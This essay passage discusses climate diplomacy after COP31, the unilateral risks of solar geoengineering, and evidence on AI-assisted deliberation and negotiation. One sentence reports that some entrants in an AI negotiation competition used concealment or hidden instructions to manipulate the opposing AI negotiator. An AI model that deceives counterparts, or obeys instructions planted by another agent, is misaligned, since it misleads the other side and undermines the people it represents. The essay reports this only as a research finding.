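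The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the wider UN climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). It sent no official delegation to COP31, the UN climate conference held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Volcovici's *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026) reported that many Democratic politicians went anyway and promised that the country would return to Paris "with humility". A future president could rejoin the agreement quickly, but only members of the convention can belong to it, so once the United States has left the convention, it would have to rejoin that first.

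The conference failed to agree on its main text, the "Antalya pact". According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours. The pact lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, the money that helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt. Writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, Chatterjee and Kung blame the European Union for threatening to walk out over fossil fuels in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026). They report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak promises on finance.

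Developing countries also objected to the European Union's carbon border charge. The charge makes importers of goods such as steel and cement pay for the emissions from producing them, so that European factories don't lose business to countries without a carbon price. It resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties, but CFCs were a small group of chemicals, while almost every product involves some carbon dioxide.

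Smaller groups made more progress. About 80 countries set a goal of getting 35% of the energy people use from electricity by 2035, and a growing number support plans for moving away from fossil fuels. These groups can act without the consent of countries that disagree, but those countries can keep emitting.

### A technology that one country could use alone

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. Aircraft would spray tiny reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, into the upper atmosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 released such a gas and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two.

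In *The Cost of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection through 2100* (2020), Wake Smith estimated that each degree of cooling would cost about $18 billion a year. A country with an economy of $4 trillion, roughly the size of India's, would break even if one degree of cooling raised its output by about half a per cent. Each country is tempted to do too little to cut emissions, but the country that wants the most cooling could use geoengineering to impose it on everyone. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem.

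Suppose one country wants 1.5°C of cooling, a second wants 0.5°C and a third wants none. Without an agreement, the first can spray enough particles to cool the planet by 1.5°C, and the others can't opt out. Changes in rainfall might harm them. The particles could also slow the recovery of the ozone layer, a risk covered by NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). And because carbon dioxide would keep building up, suddenly stopping the spraying would bring back much of the warming the particles had offset within a few years.

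No country could do this secretly or overnight. The fleet would need new high-altitude aircraft, and other states could respond with sanctions or even force. Although inventions that make emissions cuts cheaper reduce the need for a climate treaty, those that make geoengineering cheaper worsen this problem by increasing the number of countries that could start without one. Better climate models could help by predicting who would gain and who would lose, but they might also deepen the dispute, since a country that learns it would lose has a stronger reason to object.

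Governments have not even agreed to study solar geoengineering together. In 2024 Switzerland proposed a UN expert group on the subject, then withdrew the proposal when countries could not agree on its wording. The following year Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million to develop reflective particles.

### Whether AI could help people agree

Optimists can reply that governments bargain badly and that greater intelligence would help them find better deals. Suppose closing some coal plants in country B is worth $150 billion to country A but would cost B $100 billion. Any payment from A to B between those amounts would leave both better off. Negotiators might miss the deal because they distrust each other's figures or never think of the payment. The Montreal fund shows that such payments can work.

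Google DeepMind tested a simpler form of help. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in Science, built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain discussed political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in these steps:

1. Each person wrote down an opinion.
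2. A language model drafted several statements that the group might share.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked the winner.
4. People criticised the winning statement, and the system wrote a new version.

In total, 5,734 people took part. In one experiment, a member of each group also wrote statements and received a bonus if the others liked them. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. They rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. A virtual citizens' assembly chosen to represent the British population gave similar results.

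The result is encouraging but modest. People would have chosen the AI's statements 50% of the time if the two kinds had been equally good, and the human writers were ordinary participants, not trained mediators. The system also doesn't check facts. Most importantly, participants didn't have to give anything up, and agreeing on a paragraph about the voting age is much easier than agreeing on who should pay to close a coal plant.

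Later projects have worked with larger groups. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, suggested and voted on ideas for their city, and AI tools from Jigsaw, a Google unit, summarised the results. More than half of the roughly 4,000 ideas won the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. This shows that people often agree more than one would expect from politics. However, residents chose whether to take part, and few people oppose better health care or more restaurants.

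Public trust could be another limit. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found them less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues argue that AI could ease the trade-off between including many people, treating them equally and letting them discuss an issue in depth, but they acknowledge that this still needs a lot of research.

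### When the two sides want different things

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei is more cautious about peace than about medicine. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace and democracy, because it can help both sides of a conflict. He still hopes it could help citizens find compromises, and he wants democracies to stay ahead in AI so they can bargain from strength. That lead would give one side more power but would not itself resolve the disagreement.

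In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues provide some evidence of how AI might serve both sides. They ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other more than 180,000 times. Friendly negotiators did better overall, but dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used concealment, or hidden instructions meant to manipulate the other AI. If every government had such a negotiator, governments might miss fewer deals, but each would also face a more skilful opponent.

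In the coal example, once A and B know that a payment between $100 billion and $150 billion would work, they still have to agree on the amount, and every extra billion for B comes from A. Either may hold out for better terms, even at the risk of losing the deal. If closing the plants is worth only $80 billion to A, no payment can satisfy both, however well they understand each other.

AI could do more to reduce mistrust between countries. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned substance, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities took action, and emissions soon fell. AI could make cheating on other treaties harder by improving the analysis of satellite and air measurements, which would make countries more willing to sign them.

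But somebody has to take those measurements. Scientists still can't explain why there is more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, in the air than countries' reports imply. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members of the Montreal Protocol met in November 2026 and discussed new monitoring stations, mainly in the global South, but couldn't agree on arrangements for countries that might host them.

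Greater intelligence could also lead to better-designed treaties, and economists have already proposed some. In 2015 William Nordhaus suggested a "climate club" whose members would share a minimum carbon price and charge a small tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to make almost every region join at a carbon price of $25 a tonne. Governments have known about the idea for over a decade, but the European Union's border charge is only a partial version of it. Nordhaus's model leaves out retaliation by non-members, which governments fear.

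Sunstein thinks a worldwide carbon tax or a system of tradable permits could make a climate treaty more attractive. Orszag and Dinan (2008), then at the US Congressional Budget Office, agreed that either would lower the total cost of cutting emissions, but doubted that either would change who benefits, because that depends on where warming does the most damage. However well a treaty is designed, heat will harm hot countries more than cold ones, so some countries will always be willing to pay more than others.

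A country that depends on oil exports can accept every finding of climate science and still reject treaty text about moving away from fossil fuels. An AI mediator could describe its position fairly and perhaps suggest compensation, but other countries would have to provide the money. Cheaper electric cars may put more pressure on such a country than any argument, because they reduce demand for its oil whether or not it signs.
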